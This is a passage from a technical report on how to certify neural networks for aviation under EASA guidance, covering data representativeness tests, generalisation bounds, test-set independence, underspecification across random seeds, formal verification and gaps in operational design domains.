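ForMuLA itself reports problems with this. The tests could reject data that looked like a good match on a graph. A different significance level could change the result, but the developer would have to justify the new level. The dataset was also limited, and some bins had few expected points or none, which made the test less reliable. The project showed that such a check is possible in a setting EASA accepts, but only for a single simple feature.

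Stefani and colleagues had the opposite problem, with 1.97 million rows of simulated data for each of two systems. These were VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which gives advice about turning. The simulations began about 55 seconds before the closest approach of two aircraft, and the aircraft under test began its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before that point.

Because the study was a demonstration of the method, Stefani and colleagues set the targets using expert judgement and engineering assumptions. For instance, they assumed a normal distribution for the aircraft's own vertical rate, because extreme rates are less common than moderate ones. They assumed a uniform distribution for the time to closest approach, because a simulator that records at fixed intervals produces about as many rows for one second as for the next.

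They first tried the chi-squared test on that last parameter, where the fit should have been nearly perfect. The test rejected the data for every number of bins they tried. They therefore dropped it as a criterion and used the other two measures, with these results:

| System | Parameter | Target | Bins with data | KL divergence | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Relative altitude | normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
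| VerticalCAS | Own vertical rate | normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| VerticalCAS | Time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS | Range | uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS | Bearing | uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| HorizontalCAS | Relative heading | uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
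| HorizontalCAS | Intruder's speed | uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS | Time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Relative altitude shows why bin coverage is not enough to establish representativeness. The data cover nearly 90% of the bins, but most data points lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution is spread across the whole range from −2,800 to 2,800 feet.

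Stefani and colleagues propose that a parameter should pass only if every bin contains data and both measures are within tolerance, for example at least "good". Four of the eight parameters pass. The excellent scores for time mostly just confirm that the simulator recorded at fixed intervals.

### Why the two measures disagree

The same altitude data are rated both "fail" and "good". Stefani and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because empty bins inflate the KL divergence, while V is less sensitive to them. Empty bins can't be the main reason, because the bearing data fill 99.41% of 100 bins, so at most one bin is empty. With a uniform target, one empty bin adds about 0.09 to the divergence, and the reported value is 1.12.

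The value of V is the more doubtful of the two. If V is 0.17, the total variation distance is at most about 0.085, so moving 8.5% of the rows would make the altitude data match the target. If the target were, for example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 feet, about 38% of it would lie within 500 feet of zero. At most 47% of the data could then lie within 500 feet of zero, which is hard to reconcile with data "largely confined" to that interval. With so many rows and a floor of one in a million, a V of 0.17 would also limit the divergence to about 0.4, well below 1.04.

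The result for time in VerticalCAS shows that the published formula did not produce the table. Under that formula, a V of 0.0013 with 1.97 million rows means that χ² is about 3. For 100 bins, the chi-squared test rejects only when χ² exceeds about 123, yet Stefani and colleagues report that it rejected these data.

According to the paper's discussion, V is also divided by the degrees of freedom, which is 99 for 100 bins. This would make every V about ten times smaller, which fits the range and time values for HorizontalCAS well, although the value for the intruder's speed fits neither version. Undoing the division gives a V of about 1.67 for relative altitude, which is a clear fail. Own vertical rate and bearing would also fail, and the two measures would then agree on all four problem parameters. Range would drop from "excellent" to "moderate".

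The four problem parameters fail either way because they have empty bins. If "good" is the minimum, range would now fail too, so at most three of the eight parameters would pass. The difference matters because Cohen's thresholds apply to the undivided V. A developer who copied the method and filled every bin could call data "good" even if they were very different from the target. An assessor who receives a value of V should therefore ask for the bin counts and recalculate V.

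The target may also be wrong. Stefani and colleagues note that real encounters tend to involve small differences in altitude, so the broad normal distribution assumed as the target was partly responsible for the bad score. The simulated data may be closer to real traffic than the target was. Adding encounters at 2,000 feet until the data passed would improve the score but might make the dataset less representative. Stefani and colleagues recommend replacing the assumed targets with distributions from operational surveillance data.

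### Parameters that look right one at a time

Both aviation studies tested individual parameters. Suppose that a version of the runway detector also works at night, that 30% of real approaches are at night, and that 10% are in fog. A team collects 1,000 images:

| Condition | Real share | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 63% | 600 |
| Clear night | 27% | 300 |
| Foggy day | 7% | 100 |
| Foggy night | 3% | 0 |

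The dataset has 300 images at night and 100 in fog. Both parameters fit perfectly when tested separately, with a χ² of zero, but the dataset contains no foggy nights. The separate shares put only loose limits on how often fog and night coincide. If 10% of approaches are in fog and 30% are at night, foggy nights could make up anything from 0% to 10% of the total.

A pairwise coverage check would show that foggy nights are missing, but a single image would satisfy it, and the right proportion requires 30. A chi-squared test on the four combinations would detect both a missing combination and a wrong proportion, so the obvious remedy is to test combinations of parameters as well.

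Testing parameters together soon becomes impractical. To test all six runway parameters at once, the team would need at least five expected data points in each of the 15,625 cells. That takes 78,125 independent approaches if all cells are equally likely, and far more if some are rare. Testing only pairs is more realistic, but there are 15 of them. If the tests were independent, a perfectly representative dataset would have a 54% chance of failing at least one at the 5% level. Using a stricter level for each test would reduce these false alarms, but the team would then miss more real problems.

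The team also needs a target for each combination. Weather records may give the share of foggy nights, but a team that sets targets by expert judgement would have to estimate 375 shares for the pairs alone. Stefani and colleagues leave joint distributions out of their representativeness check and use a separate completeness check to find missing combinations.

### Comparing whole images

For camera images, EASA warns that looking only at simple parameters might be "too shallow". It mentions several methods, some from the MLEAP project, that use the images themselves.

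A sample-wise similarity analysis compares two datasets, such as the training and test data, to see whether they have similar characteristics. This can reveal a bad split, for instance if nearly all the images over water ended up in the test data. But it does not reveal gaps that both datasets share, such as a lack of images with snow.

Developers can use an entropy-based analysis to look for regions of the data that are so complex that the dataset probably doesn't represent them well enough. Entropy measures how varied or unpredictable something is. For example, a hundred images may be enough to represent runways surrounded by sea but not runways in cities, where the surroundings vary more. The result depends on what the developer calculates the entropy from, and EASA asks applicants to take care with this.

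The most general proposal is the distribution discriminator, which EASA takes from a 2020 report that it wrote with Daedalean. The discriminator is a function D that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it is in-distribution. It has to meet two requirements:

1. D gives a high probability for datasets that are in-distribution.
2. D gives a low probability for datasets that are out-of-distribution.

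EASA does not prescribe how the discriminator D works internally. A developer might train a second network to tell the dataset apart from a trusted sample of operational images, and treat the dataset as representative if the network does no better than guessing. The images need no labels, so the developer can check the discriminator with any datasets known to be in or out of the distribution. The discriminator also has an advantage over the parameter tests, because it might react to a difference in background or colour that nobody had listed.

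Both requirements are hard to verify. The first needs a trusted sample of the target distribution, which is what the team was trying to obtain. If that sample has no snow, D will accept a dataset without snow. The second requires someone to choose the out-of-distribution datasets. A discriminator that rejects night images, images from another camera and images of motorways may still accept other out-of-distribution data.

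Even an ideal discriminator could not detect the absence of a very rare condition in a small dataset. In the earlier example, a random sample of 1,000 approaches has a 37% chance of missing haze with the sun ahead, so a discriminator that treated its absence as suspicious would reject many good datasets. The sample would need about 3,000 approaches to reduce the chance of missing the condition to 5%.

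### Natural proportions and rare dangers

The conditions in which a network is most likely to fail are often rare, so a dataset with natural proportions contains few examples of them. To be 95% confident that the runway detector fails in less than 1% of approaches in haze with the sun ahead, a team needs about 300 independent successes in that condition and no failures. A team that collects approaches at random needs about 300,000 to get 300 in that condition.

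Goodness-of-fit measures do not help here, and can even give the more dangerous dataset a better score. Of the two datasets of 1,000 images at the beginning of the report, dataset B would score better because its proportions were nearly natural, whereas dataset A was evenly spread. But dataset B had no image of haze with the sun ahead, where the detector failed.

| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B |
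|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.58 (fail) | 0.006 (excellent) |
| Cramér's V | 7.9 (fail) | 0.03 (excellent) |
| Finds the fault | yes | no |

Collision avoidance is a more extreme case. Two aircraft come dangerously close on only a tiny fraction of flights, so data with the natural proportions of all flying would contain almost nothing for the network to learn from. The simulations that Stefani and colleagues used consist entirely of encounters. Their targets therefore describe what encounters look like, and another part of the safety assessment has to establish how often encounters happen. This works well when a rare event has a clear definition, but a team can't define which cases are "difficult for the network" until it has trained one.

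Developers can also keep two test datasets, one with natural proportions and one full of hard cases. Since EASA expects the training, validation and test data each to be representative, the hard cases would probably have to be a fourth dataset. The failure rate on the hard cases doesn't directly estimate the failure rate in operation, because the team chose them for being hard.

Another option is to oversample the rare conditions and then correct the result, as in the road-sign example, by weighting the error rate e_i in each condition by the condition's real share:

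overall error rate = Σ p_i · e_i

For dataset A, this gives 0.001 × 100% = 0.1%, which is the true rate, compared with 25% before the correction. After reweighting, dataset A therefore reveals the fault and gives the right error rate, although it failed every measure of representativeness. Reweighting cannot repair dataset B, because the images it lacks cannot be weighted.

A reweighted estimate can be imprecise, because images of rare conditions take the place of images of common ones. Dataset A has only 250 images in clear weather with the sun behind, and even if the detector gets all of them right, its true error rate in that condition could be as high as 1.2%. That condition makes up 70% of approaches, so the team could not rule out an overall error rate of 0.8% or more. To do so, it would also need many more images of common conditions.

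The accuracy of the result also depends on the team's figures for the real shares, and the weights correct only the balance between conditions. If all 250 hazy images come from one morning at one airport, no weighting can make them represent haze at other times or airports.

Oversampling is riskier in training. A team with recordings of four approaches in a rare condition can show each one to the network a hundred times, but the network may memorise them. Cody and colleagues' experiments with rotated digits also suggest caution, because adding a few images of new combinations made the result worse.

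A developer can avoid the formal conflict with DM-07-2 by declaring the oversampled distribution to be "the right distribution" for the training data. This is defensible if the developer says so openly and either measures the final error rate on data with natural proportions or corrects it for the oversampling. Otherwise, any data the team had collected could be called "representative".

### Can synthetic data stand in for real data?

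If real examples are too rare or too dangerous to collect, developers can simulate them. Engineers who predict engine failures often have to do this because airlines repair engines before they fail, so few records end in a failure.

EASA allows developers to fill gaps with synthetic data but is stricter about the final test. Ideally, the test data are real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate an existing model that is accurate but slow or large. All the test data for a surrogate model can come from the original model.

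The exception is reasonable because the original model defines the right answer. A network that replaces the ACAS Xu lookup tables has to reproduce those tables, so data generated from them are genuine examples of what it must learn. Whether the tables give good advice in flight is a separate issue. A rendered image of a runway in haze only approximates what a camera would see, and the renderer may get the glare or the scattering of light wrong in ways that matter to the network but not to a human viewer.

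Simulations can unintentionally narrow the data, as they did in the collision-avoidance study. The intruder always flies level in the VerticalCAS data, and the aircraft under test always flies at 865 feet per second in the HorizontalCAS data. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and adjusted the ODD to match them. In real flight, however, intruders climb and descend and aircraft fly at many different speeds. Running the same simulations more times would not add this variation to the data.

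Evidence about camera images would have to come from comparing them directly with simulated ones. A team could recreate several hundred recorded approaches in its simulator, run the detector on both versions of each, and check whether it succeeds and fails on the same ones. Similar overall error rates would not be enough, because the detector could fail on different images for different reasons. In its means of compliance on independence, EASA states its preference for real test data but does not ask for this comparison or limit how far synthetic images may differ from real ones.

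The team can make such a comparison only for conditions it has recorded. The comparison can show that the simulator is realistic on clear days and in light haze, where real images are plentiful. But the team may have only three real approaches in haze with the sun low ahead, and none in snow. It then has to assume that a simulator that is accurate in ordinary weather is also accurate in the conditions it was bought to simulate. There is some physical basis for this assumption if the simulator calculates how light scatters in haze, but much less if an artist adjusted the haze until it looked right. As the MLEAP Consortium concluded about data-quality methods in general, an expert still has to judge the result, and here the expert also needs to know how the simulator works.

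## What does good test performance say about unseen inputs?

If the runway team has overcome these difficulties and has a test dataset of real approaches, drawn at random from the operations in which the detector will fly, it can make a claim about how the detector will perform on images that no camera has taken yet. Similarly, a polling company can estimate the views of millions of voters by asking 1,000 of them, as long as every voter had the same chance of being chosen.

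The best argument for coverage requirements is that they support claims about unseen inputs. EASA describes assessing completeness and representativeness as a prerequisite for performance on unseen data and for generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits, with a stated probability, the gap between the error a developer has measured and the error on new data from the same distribution. With such a bound, the developer doesn't need to show that each future image resembles one in the dataset.

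### The bound in EASA's guidance

Under objective LM-04 in Issue 02, the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA defines the gap as

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the expected error in operation. A bound then has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails because the training data happened to be unusual. EASA sets no limit for either.

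As an example, EASA quotes a formula based on the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis from 1971:

G < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the family can fit every possible set of labels. If d is one million, the network could fit some set of a million images with any labels, even random ones, so fitting those images would not show that it can label others correctly. As n grows well beyond d, the bound shrinks and memorisation becomes a less plausible explanation for a low training error.

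For a VC dimension of one million, ten million training examples and a δ of 0.01, the calculation (with natural logarithms) is:

- d · log(2n/d) = 1,000,000 × log(20) ≈ 3.0 million
- log(1/δ) ≈ 4.6
- G < √(3.0 million / 10 million) ≈ 0.55

This bound therefore allows a detector that gets 1% of its training images wrong to get up to 56% wrong in operation. Reducing the gap between the two error rates to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. A VC dimension of one million is modest for an image network, because the VC dimension of common networks is at least of the same order as the number of weights, and many image networks have tens of millions of weights.

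EASA concedes that, for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It hopes for sharper bounds and mentions compression, in which the developer simplifies the network first. The MLEAP Consortium updated a classification of the available bounds and lists misunderstanding them as a common pitfall in development, because some measures based on norms (roughly, the size of the network's weights) correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who relied on such a measure could choose the worse of two networks.

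Real networks usually perform far better on new data than a large bound guarantees, because the formula has to cover the worst case for every network in the family and any distribution of inputs. When the bound is large, the developer therefore needs other evidence to be confident that the network will perform well.

Under LM-14, the applicant should check the anticipated bounds with the test data. This check is less informative when the bound is loose. For example, if the training error is 1% and the bound on the gap between training and test error is 0.55, a test error of 3% is within the bound (a gap of 0.02), but so is a test error of 50% (a gap of 0.49).

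### What the test data can show by themselves

EASA suggests a way around the problem, which is to derive the bound from the test data. Such a bound does not depend on the complexity of the model, but the applicant needs a large test dataset in addition to the training data. A standard formula for it is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the margin of error as

ε = √[log(2/δ) / (2n)]

where n is now the number of independent test examples. The VC dimension doesn't appear because the network is already fixed when it meets the test data and has had no opportunity to memorise them. With 10,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. If the detector gets 3% of the test images wrong, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is between 1.6% and 4.4%. This holds whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

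If the detector makes no errors on n test examples, the team can set an upper limit on its true error rate, p. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. Zero failures in 10,000 examples therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.03%. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

These formulas also help with the disagreement over whether 30 or 300 images per pair of parameter values are enough. If the detector succeeds on all 30 images, its error rate for that pair could still be as high as 9.5%. With 300 successes, the limit is 1%. Since each image contains 15 pairs, 7,500 images could provide 300 for each of the 375 pairs, if the images are spread evenly across the pairs and each comes from a different approach. The developer and EASA can then discuss an acceptable error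 rate, which is easier to connect to safety than a number of images.

The bound applies to the average over the whole distribution, so it can hide a rare condition in which the detector always fails, just as the earlier test on dataset B hid one.

### From images to flight hours

Aviation safety assessments usually work with failures per flight hour. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits depend on how serious a failure would be. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule to these limits.

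| Consequences | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

No test programme can reach the figures in the last two rows. EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B keeps machine learning out of most functions those figures would apply to, but even the first row is very demanding.

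For conventional software, regulators accept the evidence from DO-178C instead of a measured failure rate, and a developer could ask for the same treatment for a neural network. But much of that evidence comes from tracing code to requirements, which is not possible for learned weights, so the argument has to rely more on test results. EASA also wants applicants to feed the measured performance back into the safety assessment (LM-09).

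To do this, the runway team has to convert errors per image into failures per flight hour. Suppose that the detector processes four images a second during the last 75 seconds of its range, or 300 images per approach, and that there is one approach for every two flight hours. A single wrong image is harmless because the system smooths the results, but five in a row produce dangerous guidance. In the test, the detector gets 1% of the images wrong. The failure rate then depends on how the errors are distributed:

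| How the errors occur | Dangerous approaches | Failures per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 3 in 100 million | 1.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| In every image of 1% of the approaches | 1 in 100 | 5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |

The same error rate per image can produce system failure rates that differ by a factor of more than 300,000, depending on whether errors are independent or persist from one image to the next. The real system's failure rate will lie between these extremes, but haze and a low sun last across many images, so it would be unsafe to assume that errors are independent. Shahbeigi and colleagues also had to allow for persistent failures when they derived requirements for their lane detector.

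The team can avoid the conversion by counting dangerous approaches directly. At one approach per two flight hours, a limit of 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour equals 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per approach, and the team would need 150,000 approaches without a dangerous failure to show that the system meets it. If a separate monitor caught 99% of the dangerous outputs, 1,500 approaches would be enough, but the team would also need evidence for the 99%.

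### How independent are the samples?

All these calculations assume independent test examples. In MOC DM-07-5, EASA asks developers of safety-related applications to allocate the test data independently from the training and validation data, which it explains as having "no common data point". A team could satisfy that wording and still split consecutive frames of one approach between the training and test data, unless its own data quality requirements keep each approach in a single dataset.

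Even if no approach appears in both datasets, the test images still depend on each other. Suppose that the test data contain 100 approaches of 300 frames each. A common formula for the effective number of independent examples is

n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the total number of images, m is the number per approach, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two images of the same approach. For the 30,000 images, it gives:

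| Correlation ρ | Effective number of examples | Approximate margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 7,500 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 970 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 13.6 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes 97% of the apparent evidence. If the detector makes no errors, a team that counts frames would claim an error rate below 0.01%, while a team that counts approaches would claim only a rate below 3%.

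The approaches may not be independent either. If all 100 took place at five airports and the detector's errors depend mainly on the surroundings, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 100. The team could hold back all the images from some airports for the test, but the number of those airports would then limit the precision of the result.

The developers must also finalize the model before testing it. EASA warns that going back to development after testing may invalidate the test dataset, but the effect depends on how the team uses the results. If it tests 20 finished models on the same 10,000 images and chooses the best, the margin grows only from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. But if engineers look at the failures and collect similar training images, the next model depends on the test data and neither margin applies. AMLAS avoids this by keeping the verification data away from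 the developers.

Independence also doesn't help if the team sampled from the wrong distribution, because the bound then describes approaches that the aircraft will not fly.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A test score measures how often a network is right under the tested conditions, but networks with the same score can have learned different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The model the developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

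D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person is infectious. The early data reveal this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. More data from the early weeks would not show which pair is right. They found pairs of β and D whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

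They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different seeds. They also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, which differed only in the last stage of training. They tested both on ordinary images from ImageNet, a standard collection, on altered versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

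| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost identically on ordinary images but differed by several points on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images had no clear correlation with its accuracy on altered ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped. In most rows, though, the drop in average accuracy is much larger than the differences between copies. For a developer, the fact that every copy does badly on blurred images is therefore a bigger concern than which copy does worst.

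The averages also don't show how often two models differ on individual images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

In an experiment similar to the earlier case of a replacement camera, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to detect eye disease, using images from four types of camera. The copies differed more from one another on images from a fifth type than on the standard test data. There were only 287 images from the fifth type, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007).

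D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data that pushes every model towards the same mistake. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles, any accurate model will tend to use the ink, and retraining with another seed won't help. With underspecification, training may be able to produce a good model, but nothing in the process favours it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) formalises a similar point by measuring underspecification as the share of possible models that fit the training and validation data well but make different predictions on other distributions.

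More recent experiments show that models can diverge sharply. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted every training example. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second also requires them to be properly nested. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which satisfies only the first.

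All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. When strings like ")(" were scored by the nesting rule, one group of models got close to 0% because it followed the counting rule, while another group scored highly. The number of layers and weight decay, a training setting, had the most influence on which group a model fell into, but the random seed also had an effect. A third, smaller group classified unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. These models cannot have used such a crude rule on familiar strings, given their accuracy there, so testing on additional familiar strings would not have revealed it.

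Li and colleagues also found that some models had internal components that tracked nesting on familiar strings, and that these models usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. A developer could therefore learn something about untested inputs by looking inside the network. But the task was tiny and the researchers knew the likely rules in advance, which is not the case for runway images.

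Models with similar accuracy can also disagree often on ordinary prediction tasks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports an ambiguity of up to about 50% in sets of such models. Ambiguity usually means the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with a reference model, so it is much higher than the disagreement between a typical pair. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that differences between seeds increase the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

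Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reduced such disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. They corrected outliers that no good model could predict, used validation data to remove local biases, and reconciled pairs of models that disagreed. However, models that agree can still be wrong, as ten runway detectors could all be about a snow-covered runway. Validation data can also correct a bias only in the conditions they include.

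The test-set bounds still hold for the particular network that will fly, because that is the network the team tests, as long as the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Within that distribution, differences between seeds may matter little. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan, which found that seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second. But the team cannot tell from the test score which rule the network will follow once the aircraft leaves the sampled conditions.

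EASA deals with part of this. Under LM-11, the applicant should analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, and EASA mentions random initialisation as a possible source of instability. Under LM-13, the applicant should test the trained model in adverse conditions, including out-of-distribution cases. EASA gives snow and fog as examples, so a team following this guidance might notice that its ODD has no parameter for snow. However, EASA doesn't explicitly ask for the two checks together. A team could retrain its detector ten times, see nearly equal scores on ordinary test data and conclude that the training is stable. Running all ten detectors on the LM-13 images would be a better check, and would take little extra work once the images exist.

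### What formal verification adds

Formal verification can cover inputs without sampling them, including inputs that no dataset contains. A verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a network has a certain property for every input in a region. For a collision-avoidance network, the property might be that it never advises a climb when the intruder is 300 to 600 feet above and closing.

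Proving that a network satisfies a property across a range of inputs is feasible when the network has few input variables and each has a clear meaning. A developer can test an ACAS Xu network on every entry in the lookup tables, but in flight the network also receives values between the entries, and only a proof can cover all of those. With a proof, the developer also need not argue about how many examples each cell needs, at least for the proven property.

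For camera images, nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a runway looks like. Verification therefore usually concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image x don't change the network's answer. Le and Cao define it like this, where f is the network's output:

for all x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε: the highest-scoring class in f(x₀) is the same as in f(x)

The experiments measure the distance between two images as the largest change in any single pixel. On handwritten digits, the networks differed most at an ε of 0.007. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than two of the 256 shades of grey, so a similar proof for a clear runway image would not cover the same runway in haze. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they currently appear limited to such local evaluations. It suggests using them to search for inputs that fool the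 model, which the team can then add to the training data.

Local proofs also depend heavily on the seed. Le and Cao trained ten networks on the digits and stopped each when it reached a test accuracy of 99.4%, so the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points. They then tried to prove robustness for 100 test images. The verifier succeeded for 54.3% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. On images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. The verifier had five minutes for each image, so some of the variation may reflect how easy the networks are to analyse rather than how robust they are.

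A team could train many networks and keep the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this treats luck as an improvement. On the Mars images, the correlation between the results for one half of the test images and the other was sometimes as weak as 0.31. The objection is right for local robustness, because 100 images are only a sample. It doesn't apply to a proof about a whole region of a collision-avoidance network's inputs, because that proof is valid no matter how many networks the team tried.

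Verifiers can also make mistakes. Computers round numbers, so a property that holds in exact arithmetic may fail on a real machine. In a 2025 benchmark of such cases by Manino and colleagues, which Le and Cao cite, 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. The same verification can also give different results on different hardware, so a developer who proves a property of a network on a workstation still has to show that it holds on the aircraft's computer. EASA expects that checking whether a model keeps its properties when converted to run on that computer will require specific methods, such as formal ones.

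## What about situations that nobody listed?

The main objection to coverage claims is that a completeness check compares the data with an ODD that people wrote, so it can't reveal a parameter they forgot. For example, a runway dataset with no winter images can score 100% if the ODD doesn't mention snow.

The objection applies to safety standards more widely. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that industry standards focus on specifically identified hazards, whereas a driverless vehicle operates in an open world.

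### Three kinds of gap

An input can lie outside the data in three ways:

| Gap | Runway example | Result of the completeness check | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed combination has no data | Haze, worn concrete and a low sun together | An empty cell | Collect images or exclude the combination |
| A value is outside the stated range | Visibility of two kilometres | No gap, because the ODD excludes it | Switch the detector off, or widen the range and collect images |
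| A factor is missing from the description | Snow on the runway | No gap | Nothing, until someone thinks of snow |

The team can routinely handle a missing combination, as long as the check counts combinations of that size. It can also handle an out-of-range value of a factor such as visibility, because instruments can measure it. If a factor is missing from the list, nobody has a reason to act. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect the resulting inputs (novelties), because developers who could detect the factor would have made it a parameter of the ODD. This is slightly too strong, since an aircraft may carry a thermometer that nobody thought to connect to the component, although the thermometer only helps once someone knows that temperature matters.

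The paper's example of an unlisted parameter is temperature. A network supports take-offs, and its ODD has only two parameters, altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the speed of sound). Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. An aircraft that would be at Mach 0.3 at the temperature the developers assumed might be at Mach 0.225 in hotter air, and it would get the network's response for that lower value. Both values are within the ODD, so nothing looks wrong. The figures are exaggerated, because the air at 14,000 feet would have to reach about 190 °C to have this effect, but a smaller error could arise in the same way.

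A missing parameter can also make an ODD too narrow. Suppose the runway detector works at a visibility of two kilometres if the runway lights are on. If the table has no parameter for lights, the team will treat all images taken at that visibility as outliers, including many that show approaches the detector could handle.

Kaakai and colleagues expect people to discover these mistakes during testing, when they validate the ODD, or in service. In 2023, they noted that aviation standards did not yet contain a process for developing an ODD, validating it and verifying its coverage.

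The data may cover a factor that nobody listed. If a few hundred of the recorded approaches ended on snow, the network may have learned to handle snow even though it isn't in the table. Safety depends more on how much of the operation is unlike anything in the data than on whether anyone has named the difference.

### What a small unsampled share can cost

Let q be the share of approaches that take place outside the sampled conditions, and let p be an upper limit on the failure rate inside them. If the team knows nothing about the detector's performance outside, it can limit the overall failure rate only to

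(1 − q)p + q

Suppose that p is one in a million and q is one in a thousand. The limit is then about 1,001 failures per million approaches, and 1,000 of them come from q, so even a detector that never failed in the sampled conditions would only reduce the limit to 1,000. Yet showing that p is one in a million takes about three million approaches without a failure. To bring the limit down to two in a million, the team would also have to show that q is no more than one in a million.

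The formula assumes the worst, which is that the detector always fails in unsampled conditions. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that not every rare case is difficult, even if nobody saw it during development. If the detector fails in a share f of the unsampled approaches, the last term becomes q·f:

| Failure rate in unsampled conditions (f) | Overall limit per million approaches |
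|---|---|
| 100% | 1,001 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 2 |

Even if the detector succeeds in 99% of the unsampled approaches, those approaches contribute ten times as many failures as all the others. The team also cannot measure f directly, because it would have to sample the conditions first, and those conditions would then no longer be unsampled.

A random sample of real operations avoids part of the problem because it includes snow about as often as it occurs, whether or not the ODD lists it. If the detector has no failures on 10,000 such approaches, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate, and this covers snow and everything else that occurs in those operations. But a team that wants to claim a much lower rate usually can't record enough approaches. It has to rely on simulations, proofs or tests of selected conditions, and because these leave out any condition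 that nobody selected, the team also needs a figure for q.

### Can the team estimate q?

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate such a share while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind that has never occurred before:

estimate of q = K₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and K₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose the team reviews 10,000 flights, assigns each to one kind of event, and finds 40 kinds that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next flight will bring a new kind is then 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

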